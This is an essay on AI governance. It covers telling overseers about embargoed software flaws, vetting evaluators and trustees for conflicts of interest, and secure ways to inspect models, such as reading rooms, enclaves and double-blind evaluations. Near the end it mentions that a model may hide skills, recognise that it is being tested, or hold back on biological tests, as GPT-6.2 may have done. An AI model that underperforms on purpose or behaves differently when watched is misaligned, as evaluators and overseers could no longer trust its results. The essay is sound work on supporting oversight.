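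Anthropic also publishes a hash of each finding before it reveals the flaw. A hash is a short string of characters computed from the details, and nobody can practically turn it back into the original text. When Anthropic later reveals the flaw, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the details match. The public entry shows the severity once the software's maker has the report, and the project's name only when the disclosure period ends. The dates come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash appeared, so they are weaker evidence than the hashes. A developer could give its trustees a similar hash on the day it finds a flaw, so that they could detect any later change to its account.

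### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act limits how long a manufacturer can stay silent about a flaw that attackers are using. The Act covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU, and its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns of active exploitation must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of having a fix or workaround. The reports go to a national cybersecurity response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must also inform affected users.

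In the example case, the maker of the flawed software would have to report the flaw, but only if someone malicious exploited it. Finding it in a good-faith test doesn't trigger the duty to report. The AI developer would also have to report if it sold a covered product in the EU, such as a downloadable app, that contained the exploited flaw. A model that customers reach only through a website might not be a covered product.

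While legislators were drafting the Act, dozens of security experts warned in an open letter that it would give governments a store of information on unpatched flaws, which spies might misuse and hackers might steal. The final text lets the national team delay passing on a report for security reasons. In especially sensitive cases, ENISA at first learns only that a report exists, what general type of product and exploit it concerns, and that the rest is being withheld on security grounds. EU legislators evidently thought ENISA should know that much even though it has no part in writing the patch.

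### Does an embargo justify silence towards overseers?

An embargo protects users by limiting knowledge of a flaw to people who can help fix it. A trustee can't write a patch, so there is good reason to withhold the technical details from her. This doesn't justify hiding the flaw's existence, because she and the director have to judge a different risk from the one the embargo addresses.

If the model found the flaw during testing, a customer could perhaps use the same model to find it again. Releasing the model before users have the fix may therefore expose the flaw that the developer is keeping secret. The board could delay the release or insist on stricter limits on cyber work until the patch is out, but only if the directors know that the unpatched flaw exists.

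Silence also prevents anyone outside the staff from checking that the developer reported the flaw. A report can stall because an engineer is busy or the maker's email address no longer works, and the board would not learn of the delay until the flaw became public, perhaps through an attack.

A developer that promised the maker confidentiality should check whether that promise bars it from telling its overseers. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's disclosure policy mentions directors or trustees, let alone forbids telling them. If the developer did promise strict confidentiality in writing, it can ask the maker for permission to give its overseers a description that doesn't identify the product, and it can reserve the right to do so in later agreements.

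Project Glasswing shows that such terms can change. The partners originally asked for the confidentiality agreements, according to an Anthropic spokeswoman quoted by Tech Brew. Anthropic later let them share findings with regulators, industry bodies, maintainers and the press, subject to the usual rules of disclosure, according to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*. Anthropic was also preparing to brief the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, who don't write patches themselves, on what the model had found in the financial system.

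### A minimum notice

A developer should give every overseer with a role in the release a notice with at least four facts:

- An unpatched flaw exists.
- Its severity, on whatever scale the developer's security staff use.
- The affected systems in general terms, such as "software that many businesses run on their servers".
- The date on which the developer expects the embargo to end.

The director can judge from the severity whether the flaw deserves his attention, and get an idea of who could be hurt from the general description. He can compare the embargo's end date with the release schedule, and ask on that date what happened. If the date slips, the developer should send him a new one with the reason.

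A developer with thousands of open reports can't sensibly send the overseer a notice about each one. For most reports, a regular table showing how many are open, how severe they are and how many have passed their deadline would be enough. The developer should send a separate notice when a flaw could affect a decision the overseer is about to make.

### Markets and attackers

Even a few facts about an unpatched flaw could be worth money. Intel's chief executive, Brian Krzanich, sold millions of dollars' worth of Intel stock and options in November 2017, months after the company learned of Meltdown and Spectre. Two senators asked the Justice Department and the SEC to investigate (Office of Senator Jack Reed, *Senators Urge SEC, DOJ to Investigate Intel CEO's Stock Sales*). Intel said the sale was unrelated to the flaws (Fortune (2018)). Whatever his reasons, the episode shows that the people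 an embargo has to include can be as tempted to trade on what they know as any overseer.

An overseer who knew which company made the flawed software could bet against its shares. Insider-trading law can apply to people outside the company whose shares they trade. In *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997), the Supreme Court applied it to a lawyer who had bought shares in a company that his firm's client planned to take over. The developer should therefore leave the software maker's name out of the notice and have overseers promise in writing not to disclose the notice or trade on it.

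A notice could also show an attacker where to look. This danger has grown because an attacker with a capable AI model can search a whole category of software much faster than a person could. The Meltdown embargo broke early because outsiders drew the right conclusion from a few unusual patches. Manion warned that telling the public about a flaw without offering a defence helps attackers.

Google has decided that the benefits of a public notice outweigh this risk. Since July 2025 its Project Zero team has announced, within about a week of each report, which maker received it, which product is affected and when the deadline expires. Tim Willis, who announced the trial, called it "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers" (Willis (2025)). The security expert Bruce Schneier had mixed feelings about it (Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*). Google was still publishing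 these notices on 3 November 2026, when its list included six flaws past their deadline, five of them in its own Android and Pixel products (Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*). That doesn't prove that no attacker has used the list, and some of the products on it are such obvious targets that attackers would search them anyway. But Google's public notices contain more information than the minimum notice, which would go to only five people in confidence.

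Attackers now learn little from hearing only that a serious flaw exists. Anthropic's dashboard implies that more than 4,400 of the flaws it has reported to open-source projects have no patch that it knows of. The risk in a notice comes from its description of the affected systems, because a phrase such as "the software that runs most of the world's mobile networks" might identify a single product. When a description is that narrow, the developer should use a broader one.

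### The software flaw in the example case

The developer should report the flaw to the software's maker immediately, without waiting for the board to discuss the release. The maker needs the full details, and US export law allows the developer to send them abroad to the people who will write the fix. The developer should then tell the director, both trustees and the evaluator that the model has found a critical flaw in widely used software, that the maker has the report, and that the developer expects the embargo to end in 90 days. This notice contains no technical instructions, so the London trustee can receive the same one as her American colleagues.

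The adviser needs these facts to judge the risk analysis, but the adviser's other client is an investor who could profit from them. The developer should withhold the notice until the adviser has promised not to share it or trade on it, and the developer has decided whether to trust that promise.

Leaving out the name of the software also protects the overseers. Suppose one of them sits on the board of a hospital that runs the software. If he knew the name, he would have to choose between keeping his promise of confidentiality and warning the hospital. If the hospital needs a warning before the fix is ready, the decision belongs to the software's maker and its coordinator, who can warn every hospital at once.

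The release is less than 90 days away, so the director's most useful question is whether the model would find the flaw again for a paying customer. The developer can test this on the release version with its safeguards on. If the model still finds the flaw, the director has a strong case for delaying the release until users have had time to install the patch, or for restricting the model's cyber abilities until then.

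## Vetting overseers for trustworthiness and conflicts of interest

Before the developer in the example case tells the adviser about the software flaw, it has to decide whether to trust the adviser's promise of silence. Vetting includes at least four different checks, and someone who passes one can fail another. For example, the cleared trustee has been through a deeper background check than any company could do, but the investigators had no reason to ask whether she understands virology or owns shares in one of the developer's rivals.

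| Check | What it involves | Risk it reduces | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and sanctions | Confirming who the person is and looking for the name on government lists of people that US companies may not deal with | Giving material to an impostor or a sanctioned person | Whether a real, unlisted person is honest |
| Security background | Criminal record, debts, foreign ties, former employers | Theft, bribery, blackmail | What the person will do next year |
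| Conflict of interest | Investments, clients, funders, job offers, close relationships | A slanted opinion, or a leak to someone who would profit | Whether an interest really changed an opinion |
| Competence | Qualifications, past work, perhaps a trial task | A wrong or shallow assessment | Whether the person is honest or discreet |

The identity check is a formality for a well-known director, but it matters for an evaluator who works remotely. North Koreans have used stolen identities to get remote jobs at hundreds of US companies. A background check is much more work and still misses some untrustworthy people. Aldrich Ames passed two lie-detector tests while he was a CIA officer selling secrets to Moscow.

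An honest adviser can have a conflict of interest, and the usual remedy is to disclose it or give up one of the conflicting roles. A manager who tells a trustee that an evaluator "failed vetting" should therefore say which check she failed.

### Models for a background check

The US government uses a 2017 directive, Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (SEAD-4), to decide who is fit for a security clearance. Its thirteen guidelines cover matters such as foreign influence, debt, drug use, criminal conduct and past handling of protected information. Officials consider the whole person, so an applicant with large debts can still pass if illness caused them and he is paying them off. If officials still have doubts about an applicant, they count those doubts against him.

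Just Security suggests that AI developers adapt SEAD-4, the US government's security-clearance guidelines, for their most sensitive jobs, with a detailed questionnaire and continuing checks. When developers vet overseers, however, they should leave out the rule that any doubt is resolved against the applicant. Almost anyone with a varied career gives grounds for some doubt, so a company could use the rule to turn away any critic it chose.

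Section 126.18 of the ITAR, the US arms-export rules, offers a narrower model. It lets approved foreign companies share US military technical data with employees from third countries under certain conditions. One way to qualify is to screen those employees for "substantive contacts" with countries such as China, Russia and Iran. The company looks for regular travel there, continuing contact with those countries' agents or citizens, business or financial ties, and other signs that the person might pass the data on. Nationality alone doesn't disqualify anyone. By these criteria, an Indian citizen with no such ties would pass, while an American with a consulting contract in Shanghai would have to explain it. An American developer can use the same questions to screen overseers, though the section doesn't authorize it to show them anything.

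The FBI does a security risk assessment of people who handle the most dangerous pathogens and toxins. It searches government databases for a fixed list of disqualifying facts, including a serious criminal conviction, unlawful drug use and, for people who are not US permanent residents, citizenship of a state sponsor of terrorism. A fixed list is predictable, and a laboratory can't easily manipulate it to exclude someone it dislikes, but it reveals little about character. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at an Army laboratory, had posted the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He died before prosecutors charged him. A panel of behavioural experts later found that his psychiatric history would have barred him from his Secret clearance if officials had known about it. Laboratories that hold the riskiest agents must now also judge whether each worker is suitable,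 and keep monitoring workers after granting them access.

The FBI's assessment applies to anyone with access to the pathogen or toxin, employee or not, but not to people who only read about it. The evaluator in the example case might need the FBI's approval to hold a vial but not to read a model's instructions for producing its contents.

The proposal that Just Security published for AI laboratories in 2026 makes the depth of the check depend on the harm a person's access could do:

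- Most employees need only a check of their immigration status and a search of the government's lists.
- People who question unreleased models, or run biological or cyber evaluations, need a review of their substantive contacts as well.
- The few who could move model weights or disable safeguards need the most rigorous scrutiny.

The SL5 Task Force, named after the highest of RAND's security levels, proposes a similar scheme in its *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. Under this scheme, an overseer such as a trustee who reads only the verdict and the scores belongs in the first group. An evaluator who questions a model without its safeguards probably belongs near the third, because it makes little difference whether she or someone else switched the safeguards off.

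### Checks designed for employees

Companies are poor at detecting foreign intelligence work, and the government has offered to help. In early June 2026, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) directed the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to partner with willing AI companies to protect the most advanced models. The help it lists includes "assisting with personnel vetting". Just Security suggests the agencies could keep sensitive information to themselves and send the company only a recommendation about each person's access.

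"Personnel" most naturally means staff, so a developer that wants an agency to vet a trustee or an outside evaluator should ask whether the offer covers them. It should ask the trustee first, since she may not want an intelligence agency looking into her life on behalf of a company she oversees.

California law makes private checks harder. Under the state's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act, an employer that hires an outside agency to report on someone for employment purposes must disclose in writing what the inquiry will cover, get the person's written consent and let them ask for a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these duties can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because a company should not show a candidate its counterintelligence assessment of him. Just Security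 suggests that Congress could override the state procedures for a small set of sensitive AI jobs.

The right to a copy of the report also protects honest people, though Lyons has a point about spies. An investigator can confuse two people with the same name, and an overseer who never sees the report can't correct it or tell whether the company is using it as a pretext. It is unclear whether the employment provisions cover a trustee or an independent adviser, since neither is an employee. A developer can avoid the question by giving them the same notice and copy that employees get.

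Employees usually accept vetting as a condition of the job, but a developer has to arrange it separately for each kind of overseer. Delaware law lets a company's charter or bylaws set qualifications for directors, so the company could require every board candidate to pass a check before election. A trustee's obligations depend on the trust's documents, and those of an adviser or evaluator depend on a contract. If the developer has arranged nothing, a sitting director who declines to fill in a vetting questionnaire still has the right to inspect records, and the refusal alone wouldn't prove an improper purpose.

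### Conflict rules for reviewers

Anthropic bars formal reviewers from having a financial interest in the company. The ban covers the reviewing organisation, the people who do the review and everyone above them in the organisation. None of those people may have a relative, romantic partner or housemate at Anthropic. Reviewers must also know how evaluations for dangerous capabilities can mislead. They must have reasons to be candid, so the policy warns against teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on AI companies continuing to work with them.

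Anthropic consults its board about the choice of reviewer. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which must approve the choice, can reject a reviewer who seems too friendly, but the search is Anthropic's, and the trustees may never hear of a better candidate whom the company left off its list. (They could of course suggest one.)

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out similar criteria for the evaluators it now brings inside: expertise, no shares in the company they evaluate, and no financial or operational dependence on it.

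These rules leave some gaps. The minimum requirements for formal reviewers concern interests in Anthropic, so someone with shares in a competitor could meet them, although she might profit from a harsh review. The requirements also don't cover the outside experts who comment on draft risk reports, who under the policy need only be "trusted" and have relevant expertise. The adviser in the example case has much the same job as these experts, so a developer that copied Anthropic's policy would have no written rule against the adviser's second client.

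METR tries to remove conflicts of interest where it can and discloses the rest in its reports. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes a useful test from METR's policy, in which staff write down every potential conflict in full and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read the list would trust the assessment materially less.

### The dispute over Accenture

On 18 September 2026 Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would lead the work, which includes attacking the models to find weaknesses and testing their safeguards. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years.

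Accenture and Anthropic were already business partners. In December 2025, Anthropic had announced the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, a consulting practice built around Claude, and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude (Anthropic, 2025). Accenture therefore earns money by helping customers adopt the product it is supposed to examine.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, came out on the same day. It asks that AI companies not own or govern their embedded evaluators, that the evaluators have no "other significant commercial business" with those companies, and that no payment depend on the findings. It also asks for protection against retaliation, including funding that continues after an unflattering report. The letter doesn't name Accenture, but Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic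 have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions the business group alongside the condition on commercial ties, and it is hard to see how Accenture could meet that condition.

Anthropic argues that Accenture suits the work because it knows how businesses use AI. The arrangement isn't exclusive, as ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports, so other evaluators can check Accenture's work. Anthropic pays for the work directly because it considers it urgent, but thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Accenture has annual revenue of around $70 billion, so it could survive losing Anthropic's business much more easily than a small nonprofit could survive losing its only client.

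The last argument is weaker than it looks, because individual employees write a firm's reports. A manager at Accenture whose bonus depends on sales of Claude services would be unhappy if colleagues at Faculty found the model unsafe, and both answer to the same chief executive. Accounting firms have faced a similar conflict. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing Enron and about $27 million from other work for it. Enron then collapsed in a fraud that the audits had not exposed. In 2002 Congress barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the listed companies they audit, which is roughly the rule that the open letter proposes.

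If Faculty reports a serious fault in Claude, an overseer should give that finding a lot of weight, because Accenture sells Claude and had a financial reason not to find one. A report that finds no serious fault would need support from a tester that doesn't sell Claude.

Nonprofits have conflicts of interest too. David Sacks, who used to advise the White House on AI, is among those who doubt that METR is independent, since it has links to people who work for Anthropic or have invested in it. METR answers that it accepts no funding from AI companies or the executives who run them (The Straits Times). Bak-Coleman thinks this kind of answer misses the point. He describes billionaires who invest in AI companies and also fund charities, charities that fund evaluators, and staff who move among the companies, charities and evaluators. One of his examples is Page Hedley, who runs the evaluator Guidelight,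 signed the open letter, and used to advise OpenAI and work for a charitable funder. Bak-Coleman asks whether anyone would trust an evaluator of BP and Shell with the same connections.

I find this more persuasive about how the connections look than about whether they affected results. His map of connections doesn't show that anyone softened a finding, and METR publicly criticised part of Anthropic's February risk report. But METR does depend on the companies for access to their models and free credits to run them, which its funding policy doesn't cover. A company could punish a harsh report by delaying METR's access to its next model.

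Several of the letter's signatories work for evaluators that would compete with Accenture for a place inside the laboratories, so they also have a stake in the rule, though it may still be a good one.

### Can a company choose its critics?

Experts have raised the concern that Anthropic and OpenAI decide who reviews them, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Vetting makes this worse, because a company that can reject an evaluator for a conflict of interest, a foreign contact or poor judgement can always find a respectable reason to reject one it fears. The company may not have to reject anybody, since evaluators who hope to be invited back will notice which colleagues it stopped inviting.

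The company has to do the identity and background checks, since it will be responsible if a thief gets in. The case for it doing the other two checks is much weaker, because it has no special ability to judge whether an outsider is independent of it and little incentive to try.

The government could do the vetting instead. It has better information and no product to sell, but it is slow and seldom explains its decisions fully. It may also be biased, either because it has a dispute with the company or the overseer or because an agency wants to use the model itself.

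The oversight body could vet its own people when it hires them, as METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes. The developer then never has to see an evaluator's debts or medical history. But an organisation will be reluctant to fail someone it has just hired, and a three-person trust has no investigators. The developer could reasonably ask for a written list of the body's checks and have an outside auditor confirm that the body does them.

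I think the most practical answer for a private company is to publish its vetting criteria and allow appeals. The developer would announce in advance what disqualifies a person, give reasons for each refusal, and let someone else hear the appeal. The security clearance system already works similarly. Under the 1995 White House order on access to classified information, a person who is refused a clearance gets as full an explanation as security allows, can reply, and can appeal to a panel of at least three people, two of them from outside the security field. Intelligence agencies can work under these rules, so an AI company can too. Its trustees or non-executive directors could hear appeals about evaluators, but they shouldn't hear appeals about themselves.

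An appeal doesn't help an evaluator whom the company never considered. To address this, Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes a common fund run by an independent nonprofit, which would choose and pay the assessors. The developer could still object to an assessor on security grounds, but it would have to name the person and state its reason.

### The cost of excluding people by nationality

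A developer that accepted only US citizens as overseers would not need deemed-export licences to show them transcripts in the United States, but it would lose many of the people best able to read those transcripts. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated, a figure cited by Just Security. Some of those researchers are US citizens, so a citizens-only rule would exclude fewer than 70%. The loss would still be large, because few people have the necessary skill and evaluators must also be free of ties to the companies.

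The same article cites MacroPolo's finding that 38% of the researchers who published at leading AI conferences in 2024 had earned their first degrees in China, up from 29% five years earlier. Its authors worry that researchers who expect suspicion in America may go to work in China instead. Such suspicion can also weaken oversight. A model's failures affect people in every country, and a board that hears only from Americans may not learn how the model behaves in Hindi or what a health ministry abroad would do with a warning.

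A jury convicted Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen, of stealing AI trade secrets from Google while employed there and secretly working with companies in China. Supporters of a strict nationality rule can cite his case, but Google knew his nationality when it hired him. It didn't know about his business ties, which a substantive-contacts review looks for. A nationality rule also would not have stopped Ames, who was an American.

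### The adviser and the evaluator

The adviser in the example case probably passes the identity and background checks, and may well be the most competent of the five. The conflict comes from the investor, which wants early news of a delay and may also prefer a reassuring opinion, since a delay could reduce the value of its shares. This threatens both the secrecy of the findings and the quality of the advice, and a confidentiality agreement addresses only the secrecy.

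The developer should ask the adviser in writing who the investor is, whether the fee depends on how the investment performs, and whether the adviser has promised to tell the investor anything relevant. Such a promise disqualifies the adviser unless the investor releases them from it. Large firms handle these conflicts by assigning the two clients to different people who don't share files, but an adviser who works alone can't do this.

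The cleanest solution is for the adviser to stop working for the investor before seeing either finding, and not to return until the release decision is public and the software maker has published its fix. The director and the trustees should receive the adviser's opinion with a note about the old connection. If the adviser won't give up the work, the developer should find someone else. Keeping the adviser but showing them only the summary would be a mistake, because the board would then receive a badly informed opinion from someone with a conflict of interest.

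Despite her citizenship, the evaluator is the easier case to vet, apart from the export licence. The developer confirms her identity and searches the lists. The nonprofit confirms that it has checked her background and reviewed her contacts with the countries of concern, without handing over her file. She declares any shares in the developer or its rivals and any job she has applied for at any of them. The nonprofit declares who funds it and whether it does other business with the developer.

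An overseer who works for a nonprofit on a US work visa has more to lose than a colleague with a US passport if the developer retaliates against the nonprofit for an unwelcome report. If the nonprofit lost its funding and she lost her job, she would usually have about 60 days to find another employer to sponsor her, change her immigration status or leave the country. The developer should promise in the contract not to end her access because of what she finds, and the nonprofit should have enough money from sources other than the developer to keep paying her.

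The developer is most likely to skip checking whether the nonprofit's reviewer is competent. She may have experience testing AI models and still be unable to tell a correct answer about this pathogen from a plausible wrong one. The developer could give her a few transcripts on a harmless organism, with errors planted by a virologist, and see how many she catches. If she misses most of them, the nonprofit should add a virologist to the team before anyone relies on its report.

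## Secure reading rooms and other ways to inspect without taking copies

A developer that has vetted an overseer still has to decide how she will inspect the material. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent checks on AI developers, calls for "deep, secure access" to non-public information. Depth and security often conflict, because the most informative kinds of access also do the most damage if abused.

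### The access ladder

The table lists six methods, roughly in order of how much leaves the developer's control.

| Method | What the overseer can verify | What can still leak |
|---|---|---|
| Oral briefing | Whether the speaker can answer her questions | What she remembers |
| Supervised reading | Whether the summary matches the documents behind it | What she remembers, and any notes she takes away |
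| Managed laptop | The same, with time to reread and compare | The same, plus photographs of the screen |
| Logged queries to the model | How the model answers questions she chose herself | The answers, some of which nobody had seen before, and her login |
| Technical enclave | How the model does on questions the developer can't see | The results, and anything that escapes through a fault in the enclave |
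| Transfer of weights | Almost anything about the model, without the developer's help | The model itself, permanently |

After a briefing, the overseer has no document to check and can't easily prove later what she heard. Reading solves both problems if the developer keeps the file. A laptop also lets her return to page 12 after page 90 has made her doubt it. (Anthropic has given METR's staff laptops as well as office space.)

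Readers will remember something under every method, but they remember short facts much better than long ones. A trustee who reads a forty-step protocol will forget most of it within hours, and she won't memorise a genetic sequence by accident, but she will remember a pathogen's name for years. A ban on notes therefore protects long technical details fairly well but hardly protects short ones. If a name is dangerous, the developer has to remove it before she reads the document.

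### Reading rooms for trade treaties

In 2015 US senators were debating a bill that would stop them from amending trade agreements, including the Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP), which 12 countries were still negotiating. NPR's *A Trade Deal Read In Secret By Only Few (Or Maybe None)* (2015) describes how senators could read the draft TPP. They went to a soundproof room in the Capitol basement, gave up their phones and read while a trade official watched. They had to leave their notes behind and couldn't ask outside lawyers or industry experts to analyse the text.

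Senators could bring aides only if the aides had high-level clearances. Joe Manchin's trade specialist didn't have one, so according to the Congressional Record (2015), Manchin couldn't take him into the room or discuss the text with him afterwards. Senator Sherrod Brown bet that none of his colleagues had read the whole document.

Orrin Hatch, who was promoting the bill, replied that every senator who complained of secrecy had been free to read the draft, and that negotiators need confidentiality to get a good deal. His second point is reasonable, but in the first he confuses permission to read a document with the ability to understand it. The Intercept (2015) also pointed out that government-appointed advisory committees, with members from companies such as Apple and Walmart, had access to the talks that most congressional staff lacked. A trustee could make a similar complaint if the developer's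 business partners were already using a model whose test results she couldn't discuss with an expert.

Under a deal reached in December 2015, members of national parliaments in the EU could read the combined drafts of the Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership, a proposed agreement between the United States and the EU. They read them in special rooms, with only a pencil for taking notes, according to EPRS's *TTIP reading rooms in EU Member States* (2016). The Berlin room opened twice a day for two hours. Its screens had no internet connection, and readers could take notes but not copy out quotations (Correctiv, *35 square meters of transparency*, 2016).

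Katja Kipping, a German MP, was one of the first to use the TTIP reading room. She had two hours for about 300 pages of legal English, or 24 seconds a page. In *What I didn't read in the TTIP reading room*, she complains that she couldn't bring even a security-cleared specialist, although the meaning of a clause often depended on how a trade lawyer might use it. She already opposed the treaty and left with the same objections, so her account isn't neutral, but a supporter would have had the same time limit.

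The European Parliament's own reading room had less restrictive rules. Its *Specific modalities for the consultation of TTIP non-consolidated and consolidated documents* (2015) required readers to sign a declaration, lock away their phones and sit with a member of staff throughout, but allowed them to take home handwritten notes on watermarked paper that the staff supplied.

In May 2016 Greenpeace released 248 pages of the negotiating texts. Greenpeace's *Leaked text shows attempts to undermine EU environment and health protection laws* (2016) doesn't explain how the pages got out, so the leak isn't evidence that any reading room failed. It says Greenpeace retyped the document to remove changes that might identify the source. Kipping had suspected that misspellings such as "teh" in the Berlin copy were there to identify leakers. Such marks can help catch a careless leaker, but a leaker can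 avoid them by retyping the text or repeating it from memory.

### Source code in lawsuits

American courts have a better record with secret documents, even though the readers work for the owner's opponent. When a lawsuit depends on how a program works, a judge usually issues a protective order that lets the other side's experts inspect the source code. Under the model order of the federal court for Northern California, the owner puts the code on a computer with no network connection, often at its lawyers' office, in a form the experts can search. The owner may watch them, but only to make sure they don't copy anything. The experts can ask for paper copies of limited portions they need for court filings or expert reports.

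The model order lets the owner object to a particular expert in advance, and a judge settles the dispute if the two sides can't. Because people remember what they read, some orders also bar anyone who has seen an opponent's technical secrets from drafting patents in the same field, often for two years. In *In re Deutsche Bank* (2010), a federal appeals court accepted that even well-meaning people struggle to put aside what they have learned. The adviser in the example case would face the same difficulty with the investor.

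The inspection of Toyota's source code shows what an expert can achieve with enough time. After drivers reported that their cars had accelerated on their own, a NASA team studied the electronics for ten months and found no electronic cause, though it said this didn't rule one out. Michael Barr, a software engineer working for people suing Toyota, then spent more than a year and a half on the code. He worked in a guarded room, and nobody could carry paper in or out. His report of about 800 pages described how a software fault could open the throttle. In 2013 an Oklahoma jury found Toyota liable for a fatal crash. Toyota disputed his theory and settled before the jury could consider punitive damages.

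The security in Barr's room was at least as strict as in the treaty rooms, but he could still produce a detailed argument for Toyota to answer, even if a verdict doesn't prove he was right about the crash. He had the expertise and time to work through the material, while Kipping had no trade lawyer and only one appointment. A developer can therefore restrict copying tightly if it gives inspectors plenty of time and expert help.

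### The Huawei centre in Banbury

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre is the longest-running precedent for inspecting a company's technology from inside the company. It opened in Banbury, England, in November 2010 because the British government was worried about Huawei, a Chinese manufacturer, supplying equipment for the country's telephone networks. Huawei owned the centre and employed its staff, who examined Huawei's products and code for security flaws. They needed the same clearance as members of Britain's intelligence services.

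In 2013, a parliamentary committee questioned whether staff at Huawei's evaluation centre could be independent of the company that employed them, and recommended that they work for GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency, instead. After a review, the UK Government decided to keep them at Huawei, mainly so that they would still have full access to its equipment, code and design teams. To compensate, the government set up an oversight board in 2014. In 2020, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre chaired the board, with a Huawei executive as deputy. The accounting firm Ernst & Young audited the evaluation centre's independence every year.

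In a July 2018 report quoted by Commsrisk, a telecoms news site, the board said it could give "only limited assurance" that the country had managed the risks. One reason was that the inspectors couldn't show that the code they had read was the code running in British networks. To show this, they needed to build the program from its source code and get exactly the program that the phone companies had installed. After nearly eight years of inspection, these cleared specialists still couldn't do that routinely.

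The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* covers the centre's work in 2020. The centre's 39 staff produced 30 reports that year, and the board praised their skill. Huawei had made progress on matching the code, but the board found "no overall improvement" towards the engineering quality Britain expected. The board also complained that a contractual matter had limited the government's freedom to choose which products the centre examined, and insisted that the government alone make this choice.

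The centre was good at finding problems but had no power to make Huawei fix them. In July 2020 the government decided to remove Huawei's equipment from Britain's 5G network by 2027, as Computer Weekly's *NCSC sees no significant improvement in Huawei’s overall security practices* recounts. American sanctions, which threatened Huawei's supply of chips, prompted that decision more directly than anything the inspectors found. The public reports were still valuable, because phone companies and Parliament could learn from them what the specialists thought without seeing any code. The government later stopped publishing them, and City A.M.'s *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* says none had appeared since 2021.

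An AI evaluator can have the same trouble confirming that the system she inspected is the one customers use. Developers often change a model, its filters or its hidden instructions in the last days before release, as OpenAI did after SecureBio's warning about GPT-6.2 Astra. The developer should give the evaluator a hash of the weights and a written record of the filters and settings she tested, then provide the same for the released version. If the two versions differ, someone has to repeat the tests that the change could affect.

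### Tests that need more than queries

The AI governance researcher Toby Shevlane named the general approach in his 2022 paper *Structured Access*. He proposed that instead of publishing a model, a developer should let people use it through a remote connection that limits what they can do. Most commercial models already work this way. It is less clear whether an evaluator can learn enough by typing questions and reading answers.

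Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that she can't. Some important tests require her to look inside the model or change it:

- **Further training.** A model may have a skill that it doesn't show. A short period of extra training on related tasks can bring the skill out.
- **Probing.** The evaluator records the numbers that pass through the model as it works, called activations, and looks for patterns in them. This might reveal whether the model recognised that it was taking a test.
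- **Steering.** She alters those numbers and watches how the answers change.
- **Word probabilities.** She reads how likely the model thought each possible next word was. A correct answer that narrowly lost to a refusal is a warning that the refusal may be fragile.

Probing could help settle whether GPT-6.2 held back on some of its biological tests. Ordinary answers alone would not settle it, however many there were, because a model that holds back can give the same answer as one that lacks the knowledge.

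These tests need the weights loaded on a computer, but it needn't be the evaluator's. She can send her code to the developer, which runs it beside the weights and returns the results. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) report in *Double Blind Evals* that many evaluators already get direct access to weights for tests such as probing and steering. They add that most struggle to get copies of the most advanced models' weights, which tend to go only to people with close relationships with the developer, such as evaluators it employs.

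### Secure enclaves

If an evaluator sends her test questions to a developer, they could end up in the next model's training data. A secure enclave is meant to let her test the model without the developer seeing her questions or her seeing the model's weights.

The enclave is a processor that encrypts everything in its memory, so that even the company that owns the machine can't read it. A test runs in four steps:

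1. The two sides agree on the software, and one of them starts the enclave.
2. The chip produces a signed hash of the software it is running. Each side checks that the hash matches the software it agreed to. This check is called attestation.
3. The developer sends in the encrypted weights, the evaluator sends in the encrypted questions, and each approves the other's code. Either may hide parts of its code if the hidden parts can use only functions that can't send data out.
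4. The enclave runs the test, delivers the results to whichever side the two have chosen, and shuts down.

OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes privacy software, tried this in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the trial, a rehearsal in which neither side put real secrets at risk. They used GPT-2 (an old public model) and five rows from a biology dataset as harmless stand-ins. Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, including 1 minute and 11 seconds of computing time.

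In 2026, two organisations ran the first double-blind AI evaluations to use real secrets, according to Google DeepMind's announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). AVERI, an AI auditing nonprofit, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models, on questions that no model had ever processed. Some were about cyberattacks or chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own secret questions. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* confirms that the evaluators never saw the weights and that Google DeepMind saw neither the questions nor the answers.

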